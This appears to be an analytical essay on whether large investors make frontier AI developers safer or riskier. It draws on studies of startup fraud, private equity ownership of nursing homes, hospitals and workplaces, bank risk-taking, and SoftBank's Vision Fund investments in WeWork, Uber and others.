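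*Criminal Deception in Silicon Valley*, based on court data about founders prosecuted for fraud between 2000 and 2023, supports the first explanation. It describes how founders faked high growth to hide how badly their companies were doing.

The features of boards, investors and funding terms explained 5.6 times as much of the variation in fraud as the founders' age, sex, education, experience and whether they had a co-founder. But they still explained only 0.016% of the variation. Such low figures are normal for rare events, and these results could not be used to identify in advance a case like Theranos, the blood-testing company whose founder went to prison for fraud.

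### Fraud that nobody caught

These data include only frauds that somebody noticed. Suppose two groups of 1,000 startups each contain 20 frauds, and half of the frauds in the first group are discovered but only a quarter of those in the second. The records would show ten frauds in the first group and five in the second, so the first would appear to have twice the fraud rate even though the true rates were equal.

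Dyck and colleagues tried to limit this problem by including the dismissed suits and by adjusting for size, valuation and age, which affect how much attention a company attracts. They also predicted when each fraud began, which may be years before anyone discovered it. This last step is weaker for the class actions, because they did not know when the fraud began and used the year the company went public instead. Those cases make up about two fifths of the 519, and a startup about to go public usually has a high valuation and many investors whether or not it is honest. But the results were similar without the class actions.

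They also studied companies that had just gone public, since these all face the same disclosure rules and the same lawyers looking for cases to bring. Among 4,094 American listings, 8.6% of the venture-backed companies faced a class action over conduct in their first two years, compared with 3.4% of the others. Adjusted for industry, year, size and growth, the gap was 4.4 percentage points, or 54% of the average rate.

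That comparison may still exaggerate the difference in honesty. Shareholders tend to sue after a share price falls sharply, and this happens to young technology companies more often than to most others. Adjusting for size and revenue growth only partly corrects for this.

Dyck and colleagues also argue that the gap comes mainly from 2013–2023, when investors were ceding more power to founders, but their estimates don't really show that. With all the adjustments, the gap was 4.5 points in 2002–2012 and 4.3 points in 2013–2023. The earlier figure is not statistically significant, but it is based on 501 companies, compared with 1,206 for the later one, which made the later gap easier to measure. There is little sign that the gap grew.

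### Active and passive money

Venture funds controlled 60% of startup boards after the second funding round in 2003 but only 25% in 2013. These figures come from Ewens and Malenko's *Board Dynamics over the Startup Life Cycle*, as reported by Dyck and colleagues, who extended its data. Ewens and Malenko attribute the decline to founders having more bargaining power, because capital was plentiful and startups needed less of it.

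The second of those causes has reversed for frontier AI developers, which need more capital than any startups before them. That should give their investors more bargaining power, but Amazon and Google accepted Anthropic shares without general voting rights, so the abundance of willing investors seems to have mattered more.

Many newer investors in startups are less inclined to supervise them. *Mutual Funds as Venture Capitalists?* (Chernenko, Lerner and Zeng, 2021) studied mutual funds' investments in unicorns, private startups valued at $1 billion or more. An early version covered 99 unicorns, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison & Foerster, also titled *Mutual Funds As Venture Capitalists?* An ordinary mutual fund must pay out its investors whenever they ask, so being stuck with shares it cannot sell is a concern.

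The contracts reflect that worry. The published version of *Mutual Funds as Venture Capitalists?* found that funding rounds that included mutual funds came with stronger redemption rights, which let investors demand their money back, and stronger rights related to a stock market listing, but less board representation. A mutual fund such as Fidelity, which invested in Anthropic before its listing, may therefore care a lot about when a company goes public but do little to oversee how it is run.

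When there are many investors, each can also assume that another has done the checking. In *Venture Capital Has a Fraud Problem*, a summary of their research for the European Corporate Governance Institute, Dyck and colleagues write that monitoring becomes "everyone's job and no one's job". *Due Diligence Dilemma* (2025), an article on venture investing after the collapse of FTX, uses the term "proxy due diligence" for a fund's judging a startup trustworthy because other reputable funds have invested. Funds that want to win deals have a reason to do this, since founders dislike slow and suspicious investors.

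Fraud seems to be more common among startups first funded in booms. For each startup, Dyck and colleagues measured early-stage valuations in its industry when it first raised venture capital. Startups funded when valuations were one standard deviation above average were 27% more likely to face fraud allegations later.

A boom could also attract dishonest founders or coincide with a fraud-prone technology. So Dyck and colleagues looked at booms that followed large investments in buyout funds, which buy mature companies. Pension funds and other big investors tend to set a single budget for private companies, and some of that money goes to venture funds regardless of the quality of the startups. Measured this way, the estimated effect of a hot market rose to 139%. This estimate is valid only if money flowing into buyouts has no other connection to fraud among startups in the same industry. That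 is debatable, since whatever attracts buyout investors to an industry may also attract fraudsters.

AI has been one of the hottest markets since 2023, so these results give a reason to expect lax checking by AI investors as a group. They are much weaker evidence about the largest investors in frontier developers, because Dyck and colleagues did not measure whether one investor was dominant. A startup in which one fund owns 38% and four others own 3% each has the same number of investors and the same combined ownership as one in which five funds own 10% each.

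They also count corporate investment arms, sovereign funds, wealthy individuals, mutual funds and hedge funds as weaker monitors. Amazon, Google and Nvidia would probably belong in this category. They are concentrated investors in the sense that each has billions of dollars at stake, but they do not supervise the way a venture fund with two seats on a five-person board can.

Withholding votes from such investors therefore has a drawback. It prevents Amazon from electing Anthropic directors who would rush out a model, but it also means that someone else has to remove any directors who tolerate a dishonest chief executive.

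The comparison with founder-controlled companies is also imperfect, because the OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's board, so neither founders nor investors control it. Meta and Alphabet are a closer match, since their founders hold special voting shares. Dyck and colleagues found that, among venture-backed companies that had just gone public, those with such shares were 80% more likely to face a class action. Companies whose founders controlled the board in the year before listing were 42% more likely to face one.

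### Better accounting controls

The evidence on internal controls is more favorable to venture backing. From their first quarter after listing, American companies must disclose material weaknesses, which are faults in their procedures that could let a significant error into the accounts. Among 694 companies that went public between 2002 and 2018, the 483 with venture backing each reported up to two fewer weaknesses in the following years than the 211 without it.

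The difference remains after matching venture-backed companies to similar ones without venture money. It also remains when the analysis uses the amount of venture money available in a company's home state to predict whether the company had venture backing. This helps separate the funds' influence from their tendency to choose well-run companies. For companies that went public between 2002 and 2010, each additional 1% in venture funds' holdings was associated with about 1.8% fewer weaknesses over two years.

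Some of these weaknesses are narrow accounting mistakes, such as recording the cost of software wrongly. Others concern how the company is organised, such as letting one clerk handle both incoming cash and the bank records that would reveal a theft. Venture-backed companies reported fewer of both kinds. The organisational kind is more relevant to AI safety, because barring the team that builds a model from approving its own safety tests separates duties in the same way.

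Companies that grew rapidly had more control weaknesses. The SEC drew a similar lesson from its case against Marrone Bio Innovations, a venture-backed company it accused of misleading accounts, and warned about companies that "grow at a pace that exceeds their control structure" (quoted in Dyck and colleagues). Investors who pay for good accountants but also demand rapid growth may both improve controls and strain them.

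Venture-backed companies report fewer weaknesses in their controls but face more fraud suits. These findings can both be true because controls mostly catch errors and dishonest employees, while many of the frauds in the lawsuits began with a chief executive who could override the controls. The companies also report their own weaknesses. Venture-backed companies that did report a weakness were more likely than other companies that reported one to have to correct their accounts later. That could mean that their reports were more informative, or that they did not report milder problems.

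### Selection

Dyck and colleagues call their predictions correlational, and the patterns could arise in several ways even if investors had no effect on fraud. For example, a founder who intends to lie has good reason to keep control of the board and avoid investors who ask hard questions. Founder control would then be a result of dishonesty rather than a cause.

Comparing each company with itself over time controls for founders who were dishonest all along, but not for problems that arise later. Suppose a startup's product stops selling. Its original investors decline to put in more money, so it turns to less careful ones, who demand a liquidation preference of twice their investment. A few months later, the founder starts inventing customers. The data would show more investors and harsher terms just before the fraud, even though the failing product caused all three.

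The within-company comparison also has a statistical flaw. A fraudulent startup's last year in the data is always the year its fraud begins, so anything that tends to rise as a startup gets older will be high in that year, even if it has nothing to do with fraud. The number of investors grows with almost every funding round, so the increase in the estimated effect of investor numbers from 8.4% to 27% may be largely an artefact.

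The results for boards and ownership are more reliable, because the flaw would tend to produce the opposite results. As a startup raises money, its founders usually lose control of the board and its investors' combined share usually grows. Yet fraud was more common when founders controlled the board and when investors owned less. The main weakness of the board result is that Dyck and colleagues knew who controlled the board in only about 28% of company-years. Startups can hide such details by not filing a form with the SEC, and those with missing information tended to have more fraud.

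Investors with real power over a startup probably reduce fraud somewhat. The evidence that having more investors causes fraud is weaker.

### Why fraud is a poor stand-in for neglect of safety

Investors were among the victims of these frauds in 89% of the SEC cases, 69% of the criminal cases and 66% of the Westlaw cases that had ended in a ruling or settlement. A large investor therefore has more reason to prevent fraud than to prevent harm to strangers. Such an investor could reduce fraud while making a company less safe, and the fraud data would not measure the change in safety.

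Neglecting safety is also often legal. Dyck and colleagues counted only cases involving misrepresentation, and left out bribery, antitrust and labour violations unless fraud was also alleged. Their count might include an AI developer that falsely told investors it had tested a model for dangerous abilities, but it would exclude one that openly cut its testing from three months to three weeks. Founders whose companies grow too slowly sometimes invent sales, but an AI developer in the same position can lawfully release its next model sooner, and that decision would not appear in court records.

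The two kinds of harm can overlap, as they did at Theranos. Its founder misled investors about the company's blood tests, and patients received wrong diagnoses and late treatment. But the public was among the victims in only 6.5% of the SEC cases, 22% of the criminal cases and 12% of the Westlaw cases. That is about 65 cases at most, including the dismissed suits and news allegations but not the class actions, for which Dyck and colleagues did not list victims.

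Repeating the analysis on only the cases where the public was the sole victim would be more relevant to AI safety than the published results. If powerful investors prevented only the frauds that cost them money, founder-controlled boards would look no worse than other boards in these cases. But there are so few of them that the analysis could detect only a very large difference.

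## Studies of ownership and safety in other industries

Nursing homes, factories and restaurants have far more accidents than AI developers do, and governments record them, so economists can compare deaths, injuries or hygiene violations before and after a company changes owners. This evidence is more relevant to AI safety than the fraud data, because the victims are mostly patients, workers and customers rather than investors. Private equity firms seem to have raised death rates in nursing homes but made workplaces and restaurants safer.

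A private equity firm buys whole companies with investors' money and a lot of debt, runs them for several years and then sells them. It can replace the managers on the first day, which Amazon and Microsoft can't do at the AI companies they fund. So most of these studies show what a profit-seeking owner does with full control. An investor in OpenAI or Anthropic presumably has a weaker effect, whether good or bad.

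### Risk-taking at banks and other companies

A bank failure can hurt many people who own no shares in the bank, as an AI accident could. Laeven and Levine (2009), summarised by Laeven in VoxEU's *Bank governance and regulation*, compared large banks in 48 countries. Their main measure of risk, the z-score, adds a bank's return on assets to its capital as a percentage of assets, then divides the total by the standard deviation of the return. For example, a bank with a 1% return, capital worth 9% of its assets and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points has a z-score of 5. This means its return would have to fall five standard deviations below average to wipe out its capital.

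Laeven and Levine found that banks whose largest owner held a bigger stake took more risk. Deposit insurance, a promise to repay depositors if the bank fails, was linked to more risk only at banks with a powerful owner. Capital rules make banks rely more on shareholders' money and less on borrowing. Stricter rules were linked to less risk at banks with many small shareholders but more risk at banks with a powerful owner. Laeven and Levine think powerful owners make up for what they lose under the rules by choosing riskier investments.

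Investors who like risk may buy into banks that already take it, and a comparison between banks can't easily rule this out. The pattern also seems to hold mainly for large banks and largely disappears in samples that include small ones.

Faccio, Marchica and Mura, in *Large Shareholder Diversification and Corporate Risk-Taking*, tested whether companies take more risk when their largest shareholder also holds shares in many others. They studied 46,691 European companies outside finance, where the largest shareholder controlled 64% of the votes on average. They measured risk by how much a company's return on assets varied over at least five years. Companies whose largest shareholder ranked at the 75th percentile for the number of companies held had returns 7.8% more volatile than those whose largest shareholder ranked at the 25th. The estimate fell to 5.4% when they allowed for permanent differences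 between owners, such as a taste for risk.

They also looked at inheritance. Heirs tended to hold fewer companies than the relatives they succeeded, and the inherited companies then took less risk. When owners bought another company, the companies they already held took more risk. Neither test fully rules out that investors choose companies to suit their taste for risk, but together the tests make it less likely that this explains all of the results.

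This finding agrees with the theory that an investor with many holdings can tolerate the failure of one. It doesn't test whether universal owners avoid catastrophes that would damage everything they own, because Faccio and colleagues measured swings in individual companies' profits. Also, few of the owners they studied came close to being universal. The average owner held stakes in four companies, and more than half held only one.

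Bauguess, Slovin and Sushka, in *Large shareholder diversification, corporate risk taking*, studied dominant shareholders who acquired special voting rights, which let them sell much of their stake and keep control. When these shareholders sold large amounts of stock, their companies then raised capital spending. This is what one would expect if owners become bolder once their wealth is safe, though more investment is not necessarily more dangerous investment. Anthropic's co-founders could sell shares and keep control in much the same way.

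### Deaths in nursing homes and hospitals

The clearest evidence that ownership can lead to deaths comes from American nursing homes. In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021) followed 4.2 million short-stay patients on Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people. They counted deaths during the stay and the 90 days after it. Their data covered about 12,400 for-profit homes between 2000 and 2017. Private equity firms bought 1,674 of these homes in 128 deals.

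A simple before-and-after comparison with other homes showed deaths rising by only about 2%. But the homes also began to admit healthier patients after a buyout, which would hide a decline in care. Gupta and colleagues therefore used distance to correct for differences between patients. Patients tend to choose a nearby home, at a median distance of 4.8 miles, so those who live close to a private equity home are more likely to go there, however ill they are. With this correction, the researchers estimated that going to such a home raised the chance of death by 11%. An earlier draft, *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?*, estimated a 10% increase and 20,150 additional deaths over twelve years.

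Staffing explains some of the extra deaths. Nursing assistants, who help patients move about and keep rooms clean, worked 3% fewer hours per patient-day. The homes employed more registered nurses for the sickest patients, whose care does not seem to have worsened, and most of the extra deaths were among lower-risk patients. An AI developer under pressure to save money might likewise keep its most prominent safety tests and cut the routine work around them.

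The distance method corrects for which patients go to which home, but Gupta and colleagues could only partly correct for which homes the firms chose to buy. They also cite research in which private equity homes did as well as others, or better, during the Covid-19 pandemic. Still, *Care or Profit?* (Orewa, Karabukayeva and colleagues, 2025), a review of twelve studies of nursing homes, found that private equity ownership was associated with more deaths, hospital admissions and breaches of care standards, although some care processes improved.

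The hospital results are less consistent. Kannan, Bruch and Song (2023) compared 51 hospitals that private equity had bought with 259 similar ones. Harms to patients in the acquired hospitals, mainly falls and bloodstream infections, rose by 25.4% relative to the comparison group. *Deaths Rose in Emergency Rooms After Hospitals Were Acquired by Private Equity* (Miller) describes a follow-up study of 49 acquired hospitals and 293 others. Emergency departments at the acquired hospitals cut salary spending by 18% and had seven extra deaths per 10,000 visits, compared with an earlier rate of 52.

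Deaths in intensive care did not rise significantly after private equity firms acquired hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Staffing cuts, ED mortality increases follow private equity hospital acquisition, study finds*. The acquired hospitals transferred more patients elsewhere, particularly sicker ones, which may have kept some deaths out of their figures.

*Private Equity in the Hospital Industry* (Gao, Sevilir and Kim, 2023) followed hospitals for up to eight years after private equity firms bought them and found no increase in deaths or readmissions among patients with heart attacks, heart failure or pneumonia. The number of administrators fell by 17% in the first few years and was down 20% by the end, while the number of nurses, pharmacists and physicians dipped and then recovered. A hospital could treat heart attacks as well as before and still let more patients fall, so these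 results contradict each other less than the headlines suggest.

*Private Equity Acquisition in Primary Care and Avoidable Hospitalizations* (Dixit, Philips and colleagues, 2026) found no meaningful change in hospital admissions and about 1.4% fewer emergency visits after private equity firms bought primary care practices. The study matched 24,397 Medicare patients of those practices with 121,939 similar patients. Its main timeline ends a year and a half after each purchase, so it could miss a slow decline in care.

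### Fewer injuries and cleaner kitchens

*Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) used a federal survey of workplace injuries to study American companies that private equity firms bought and took off the stock market. Injury rates fell by 11% to 15%, according to Terry College of Business' *Study finds private equity buyouts create safer workplaces*. Safety regulators also recorded fewer violations.

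Most job cuts came at sites with few injuries, and injury rates did not fall further where more people lost their jobs. This makes it less likely that the new owners simply outsourced the dangerous jobs, or that workers who feared dismissal stopped reporting injuries. In a 2018 draft, Cohn and colleagues also found no decline in injuries when private equity bought companies that were already private. They linked the improvement at formerly public companies to escaping the stock market's pressure for short-term results. If that is right, the benefit came as much from leaving the stock market as from the new owner.

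*Private Equity Buyouts and Employee Health*, a study of 56,000 Dutch employees, found no evidence that buyouts damaged their health. But the employees lost income and jobs, and those already in poor health lost the most.

Restaurants offer a cleaner test of how an owner's control affects safety. *The Operational Consequences of Private Equity Buyouts* (Bernstein and Sheen, 2014) examined health inspections in Florida from 2002 to 2012. The records covered more than 50,000 restaurants, and critical violations fell steadily over the five years after a buyout, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2013). Restaurants owned by the chain improved more than those owned by franchisees, who run their own businesses under the brand and over whom the private equity owner has little power. The published version of the paper also reports larger gains where the private equity partners had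 previously worked in the industry.

The study covers one industry in one state, and it measures inspection violations rather than illness among customers. Its franchise comparison is still relevant to AI, because Amazon's position at Anthropic is more like a private equity owner's position with a franchisee than with its own restaurants. One would therefore expect Amazon to have little effect on day-to-day safety work. The comparison fails where the investor has other leverage, such as control over computing capacity.

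### Pollution

*Corporate governance and pollution externalities of public and private firms* (Shive and Forster, 2019) compared American companies' greenhouse gas emissions from 2007 to 2016, adjusting for industry, location and other company characteristics. Independent private companies were less likely than listed ones to pollute or to pay penalties to the Environmental Protection Agency. Companies with private equity owners did not differ from listed companies. Among listed companies, emissions were lower where mutual funds owned more of the shares. Few companies changed owners at random, so these differences may arise because cleaner businesses attract different investors.

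*Firm Ownership and Pollution* offers a theory of why the size of a stake could matter. When a company prevents harm, a large shareholder loses more profit than a small one but gets no more of the benefit. A shareholder whose stake equals one person's share of the population, such as 0.1% in a society of 1,000 people, wants the company to do what is best for society as a whole.

This theory fits the result for mutual funds but not the one for independent private companies. Those companies usually have a few large owners, so they should pollute most if the theory is right. Financial stakes alone therefore don't explain the results. Perhaps the owners of private companies live near the factory or care about the family name.

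### Why the results differ

| Setting | Can customers judge safety? | Who pays the company? | Does harm cost the owner much? | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing homes | Poorly | Mostly the government | Apparently not | More deaths under private equity |
| Restaurants | Partly | Diners | Yes, in lost custom | Fewer violations under private equity |
| Workplaces | Rarely, though workers can | Customers | Yes, in stoppages and lawsuits | Fewer injuries after private equity bought listed companies |
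| Greenhouse gases | Rarely | Customers | Little, apart from penalties | No difference between private equity and listed companies |
| An AI product that fails its user | Mostly | Customers and investors | Yes, in lost sales | No comparable study |
| An AI catastrophe | No | Customers and investors | Only up to what the company is worth | No comparable study |

Diners can avoid a restaurant they see is dirty, but nursing home patients are often frail or confused, and published quality ratings have little or no effect on which home they choose, according to research cited by Gupta and colleagues. A business that pays for Claude or ChatGPT can judge quality far better, because it can try two models on its own code and switch within weeks. But it can't see whether the developer skipped a test of whether the model would help someone make biological weapons, so working code does much more than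 careful testing to win its business.

Competition improves only what customers notice. Gupta and colleagues cite a study in which private equity owners provided more nurses where nursing homes faced strong competition and fewer where they didn't. AI developers compete hard, but mainly on model ability, price and release dates. More competition could therefore improve reliability while shortening tests that would benefit only outsiders.

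Nursing homes get about 75% of their revenue from the government, so a patient who leaves because of poor care withholds little money. Quality fell most in homes that relied more heavily on Medicare. AI customers mostly spend their own money, which is a healthier arrangement. But investors' money, like the government's, can let a company grow without satisfying its customers. This applies more to OpenAI in its early years than to Anthropic now that it has positive cash flow. Regardless of who pays, most victims of an AI catastrophe would not be customers.

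### Debt

Interest payments at the nursing homes more than tripled after buyouts. Lease payments rose too, because owners sold the buildings for cash and rented them back. Care declined mainly at homes with larger debts and other liabilities. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights (2026) cites a study in which private equity ownership raised the risk of bankruptcy tenfold, and counts 34 bankruptcies in 2023 among health care businesses owned by private equity firms.

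Debt alone is not enough to make a company dangerous. Buyouts normally involve heavy borrowing, yet Gao and colleagues found that hospitals under private equity were no more likely to close than similar hospitals. Workplaces also became safer after buyouts. Debt probably does the most damage where managers can save cash by cutting something that nobody will miss for a while, such as safety testing at an AI developer.

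Who owes the money also matters. After a buyout, the nursing home or hospital itself has to repay the loans. SoftBank borrowed to buy OpenAI shares, but OpenAI does not owe that debt. Anthropic's fixed spending commitments to Amazon and Google are the nearest equivalent to the nursing homes' rent. Anthropic has ample cash to meet such bills, whereas people in the nursing home industry often put nursing homes' profit margins at 1% or 2%. Anthropic would be in a more similar position if its revenue fell sharply while the commitments continued.

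### Regulation

Florida's inspectors check restaurant kitchens directly, which gives owners a good reason to clean them. Nursing homes also have inspectors and published ratings, but their care got worse. So regulators have to measure the right thing, and someone has to act on the result. No American agency inspects AI developers as regularly as Florida inspects restaurants, and experts still disagree about which tests show that a model is safe.

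Some decisions are hard for any regulator to observe. *Production and externalities* (Chen and Wittry, 2026) gives the example of drug companies that marketed opioids aggressively, doing harm to society that far exceeded any legal liability. Chen and Wittry argue that owners who find it hard to monitor managers pay them for results instead, which can encourage managers to produce more even when this harms others. Few investors can follow what happens inside a training run, so they may well judge an AI company by its revenue. Many AI researchers also own shares in their employer, which gives them some of the same incentive.

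The bank results suggest that rules that make ownership less profitable could increase risk-taking at companies with a controlling owner. If a law required AI developers to hold more capital against accidents, a company with scattered shareholders might become safer, while a controlling owner might seek riskier products to make up the lost profit. This concern applies mainly to Meta and SpaceX, which their founders control, and less to OpenAI and Anthropic.

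### What an accident costs the owner

Workplace injuries are expensive for employers, so private equity owners have a financial reason to prevent them even if they don't care about workers. Work may stop while the company investigates and fixes the cause, and fewer injuries can mean fewer lawsuits and better morale, according to McCombs School of Business' *Workplace Injuries Decline After Private Equity Buyouts*. Cohn and colleagues found that companies with larger falls in injuries were more likely to return to the stock market later, which is often a profitable way for private equity to sell.

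Many AI failures can also cost investors money. If Claude deleted a customer's database, Anthropic could lose the customer and Amazon could lose cloud fees. Large investors should want to prevent that, much as private equity owners wanted to prevent injuries. They have less reason to pay for tests that protect only people with no ties to the company. The closest parallel in these studies is pollution, and companies owned by private equity did no better on pollution than publicly traded ones.

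In his VoxEU summary, Laeven suggests double liability as a way to make bank owners bear more of the damage. Shareholders in a failed bank would lose their investment and also have to pay up to the face value of their shares. He acknowledges that this would make capital more expensive and reduce lending. At AI companies, double liability would give investors more reason to avoid medium-sized accidents, but it would hardly change their share of a $10 trillion loss.

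Cohn and colleagues studied buyouts that took companies off the stock market, whereas Anthropic has joined it. If market pressure does make companies neglect safety, Anthropic's risk has increased since November. But nobody has shown that joining the market undoes the safety benefit of leaving it, and Anthropic's public shareholders hold only a minority of the general vote.

### Rare catastrophes

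All the studies of physical harm depend on events that happen often. The emergency department study covered more than a million visits to acquired hospitals, enough to detect seven extra deaths in every 10,000. If reckless investors doubled the yearly chance of a catastrophe at each of five AI developers from 0.1% to 0.2%, the chance that all five would go ten years without one would fall only from about 95% to 90%. A clean record would therefore be almost no evidence of which kind of investors the companies had.

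Owners can also learn from frequent accidents. A private equity firm that buys its tenth factory knows roughly what injuries cost and which repairs prevent them, and experience helped restaurant owners too. No investor has experience of an AI catastrophe, so an owner who reduced everyday failures could still neglect a danger that had never cost anyone money.

Banks are the best comparison for AI developers because large bank failures are rare and much of the damage falls on outsiders. Laeven and Levine dealt with the rarity of failures by measuring how close each bank was to insolvency. Researchers could try something similar for AI, such as measuring how long developers test each model or how often they release one with known problems. But economists know from many past failures that thin capital and volatile returns are dangerous for a bank, and they have no similar record of which shortcuts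 at an AI developer lead to a catastrophe.

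## Case history: SoftBank's Vision Fund

The Vision Fund is the clearest example of a very large investor pressing companies to grow. It usually held minority stakes, as Amazon and Microsoft do in AI developers, so it resembles their investments more closely than a private equity buyout does. SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, launched the fund in 2017 and eventually raised $98.6 billion, including $45 billion from Saudi Arabia. All U.S. venture funds together had taken four years to raise $143 billion (Zhan and Augusiak-Boro, 2018).

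About $40 billion of the fund was preferred stock, on which outside investors received 7% a year whether or not the investments did well. SoftBank's own $28 billion had no such protection. Suppose a $100 fund has $40 in preferred stock and owes $2.80 a year on it. If the fund's investments gain 20% in a year, the other investors make $17.20 on their $60, or 29%, and if the investments fall 20%, those investors lose 38%.

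Erickson, a finance lecturer at the Wharton business school, asks whether this annual bill explains why the fund spent about 80% of its money in two and a half years, half the time planned. It may have contributed, but Son was already inclined to spend quickly.

### Large cheques and one decision-maker

The fund often offered startups far more than they wanted. Wag, a dog-walking app, wanted $100 million, but SoftBank pushed to invest $300 million, which Erickson says crowded out two leading venture firms. Son believed that a startup with enormous funds would scare off its competitors, because nobody "wants to pick a fight with a crazy guy". That remark appears in Bloomberg Businessweek's *SoftBank Vision Fund Employees Depict a Culture of Recklessness* (2019), which draws on interviews with current and former staff.

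The money often came in instalments that depended on sales and growth targets. Light, a camera startup, had not considered making sensors for self-driving cars until Son suggested it to the chief executive. The idea helped Light raise $121 million in a SoftBank-led round in July 2018, and the company moved into the car market. A year later, it dropped its original smartphone cameras to stem its losses, and about half its employees lost their jobs.

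Son dominated the fund's decisions. On a video call in 2018, one of the fund's managing partners presented slow but steady progress at Full Truck Alliance, a Chinese shipping startup. Three participants told Bloomberg Businessweek that Son called him too conservative, demanded projections of faster growth in revenue and valuation, and threatened to change his job. Anyone listening would have learned that bringing Son a cautious forecast was risky, and some presumably passed the pressure on to founders.

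### WeWork

WeWork leased office buildings, fitted them out and rented the space to other businesses. Its co-founder and chief executive, Adam Neumann, held shares with special voting rights. In 2017 the Vision Fund committed $4.4 billion to the company, at a valuation of $20 billion. Son ignored his advisers, who had argued that rival office-sharing companies were offering much better terms.

Late in 2018 SoftBank and WeWork negotiated a much larger deal. The Los Angeles Times' *At SoftBank, blind spots threaten Masayoshi Son's $100-billion Vision Fund* (2019) describes a secret plan for SoftBank to buy out every shareholder except Neumann for $10 billion and invest another $10 billion in the company. The Vision Fund backed out over Christmas while SoftBank's own shares were falling, and Son cut the offer to $2 billion. That investment, made in January 2019, still valued WeWork at $47 billion.

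WeWork was spending cash so quickly that it now had to hurry to list on the stock market. The listing papers it published in August 2019 revealed deep losses and conflicts of interest, and investors balked. WeWork could not get a valuation of even $15 billion and shelved the listing. SoftBank and the Vision Fund had by then invested $10.7 billion and owned 29% of the company.

SoftBank responded with a $9.5 billion rescue that valued WeWork at $8 billion and, by Erickson's account, raised SoftBank's stake to 80%. Neumann used his votes to negotiate a $1.7 billion exit package while WeWork prepared to lay off 4,000 employees. SoftBank then made Marcelo Claure, one of its own executives, WeWork's executive chairman. WeWork filed for bankruptcy in November 2023. *Beyond WeWork* (Lee, 2023) puts SoftBank's losses at an estimated $11.5 billion on its shares, with another $2.2 billion of debt still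 at risk.

Son could speed WeWork up without a majority of the votes because Neumann wanted the money, but slowing it down was harder. When SoftBank cut its offer from $20 billion to $2 billion, WeWork rushed to find other investors instead of becoming more careful. An AI developer with large bills might do the same if a major investor withheld money over a safety concern.

### Uber

The Vision Fund invested $7.7 billion in Uber, but SoftBank cannot have caused the company's best-known misconduct, which happened before SoftBank's purchase closed in January 2018. In 2016 Uber concealed the theft of data on 57 million people. In February 2017 a former engineer, Susan Fowler, published an account of sexual harassment at the company, and the chief executive, Travis Kalanick, resigned that June.

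SoftBank's investment in Uber reduced the power of the company's founder, Travis Kalanick. Uber's directors agreed in October 2017 to abolish the shares that gave Kalanick and some early investors extra votes, and the change took effect when SoftBank's deal closed. SoftBank was only partly responsible, since other shareholders were already fighting Kalanick and wanted the same change, but its money helped bring about a reform that the company might otherwise have argued over for years.

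The problems after 2018 were mostly commercial. Uber went public in May 2019, and its shares had fallen about 30% by November. SoftBank also had large stakes in other ride-hailing companies, including Didi in China. The Los Angeles Times reports that concerns about passenger safety had held back Didi's growth for a year. This is probably the closest the portfolio came to a public safety problem, but the newspaper gives no evidence that SoftBank caused it or pressed Didi to fix it.

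### Controls inside the fund

Current and former employees told Bloomberg Businessweek that the Vision Fund had compliance problems, a lot of flattery of Son and an abnormally high tolerance for risk. In April 2019, for example, a managing partner sold his own shares in Guardant Health, a cancer-detection company whose largest shareholder was SoftBank. An internal review cleared him of wrongdoing, and the fund changed its procedures so that a person would check such trades. Some executives were shocked that he faced no consequences. SoftBank denied several other allegations about its staff, and its lawyer said it had "zero tolerance" for harassment.

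Many of these accounts are anonymous, and they appeared just after WeWork's failed listing, when people at the fund had good reason to blame somebody else. The accounts of dealings with Oyo, an Indian hotel company, are more specific. In October 2019 Oyo's founder borrowed money to buy more of its shares, in a funding round that doubled the company's valuation to $10 billion. People familiar with the deal said that Son had personally guaranteed the loans, and SoftBank's shareholders were not told. The fund's finance chief replied that it had not booked a profit to match the new valuation.

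Son has accepted much of the blame for WeWork. He said in 2019 that there had been a problem with his judgment, and told colleagues, "We created a monster." In June 2023 he told shareholders that he had encouraged Neumann to be more aggressive and "may be more at fault than Adam".

The fund did change for a while. By late 2019 it had strengthened its compliance, accounting and legal staff. Lee reports that Son almost stopped investing in 2022, after further losses, and adopted stricter due diligence, the checks an investor makes before buying. The second Vision Fund, which started in 2019, also made smaller investments in younger companies. SoftBank told its shareholders that by the spring of 2022 the second fund had $56 billion in commitments and more than 250 companies. That averages about $220 million per company, compared with nearly $1 billion in the first fund.

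But the second fund has since returned to very large bets, above all on OpenAI. In November 2026, SoftBank announced $3.7 billion of losses on power equipment for American data centres. Its finance chief, Yoshimitsu Goto, said the company had rushed to secure scarce equipment and now had to reassess whether it had bought the right things, according to Morningstar's *SoftBank Group Shares Fall After Surprise Quarterly Loss* (2026). He also said this was not a time to invest aggressively.

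### The investments that did well

WeWork was the fund's most famous investment but not a typical one. SoftBank reported that in the year to March 2021, the first fund's stake in the South Korean online retailer Coupang rose in value by ¥2.6 trillion, or roughly $24 billion, and its stake in the delivery company DoorDash by about $6 billion. Even Oyo, now called Prism, has recovered from its hectic expansion. It earned $225 million before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation in the last nine months of 2025, and it plans to list its shares.

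SoftBank's *Q1 FY2026 Data Sheet* (2026) gives the cost and current value of everything the first fund still owned at the end of June 2026.

| Unsold holdings of the first Vision Fund | Cost ($ billion) | Value in June 2026 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer companies, including Coupang and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok | 10.6 | 28.9 |
| Transport companies, including Didi | 16.4 | 6.8 |
| All other companies | 11.4 | 4.5 |
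| Total | 38.4 | 40.2 |

The fund's stake in Didi alone cost $12.1 billion and was worth $3.2 billion. The remaining holdings outside the consumer group had lost about 60% of what the fund paid for them. These figures make the fund look somewhat worse than it was, because the table leaves out companies the fund had already sold, some at a large profit. But the pattern is the one Broughman and Wansley describe, in which gains from a few big successes cover the losses from many failures.

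SoftBank (2026) reports that the first fund has gained $29.1 billion overall, before fees and taxes, on $87.8 billion invested. Investors had received or still held $1.28 for every dollar they had paid in.

That is a poor return for nine years of risk. *The World's Biggest VC is One of the Worst*, from the opinion newsletter Culpium, calculates that $100 put into the fund in May 2017 had become less than $126 by September 2024, while $100 in the S&P 500 index of large American companies had become $241. The comparison slightly overstates the index's advantage, since the fund collected its investors' money over several years. Even so, Son's method did not make his investors rich, and it may have failed partly because he paid too much. Excluding OpenAI, the second fund has done worse. Its total gain of $20.5 billion is less than half its paper profit on OpenAI, so its other investments have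 lost roughly $25 billion.

### Did SoftBank cause the weak controls?

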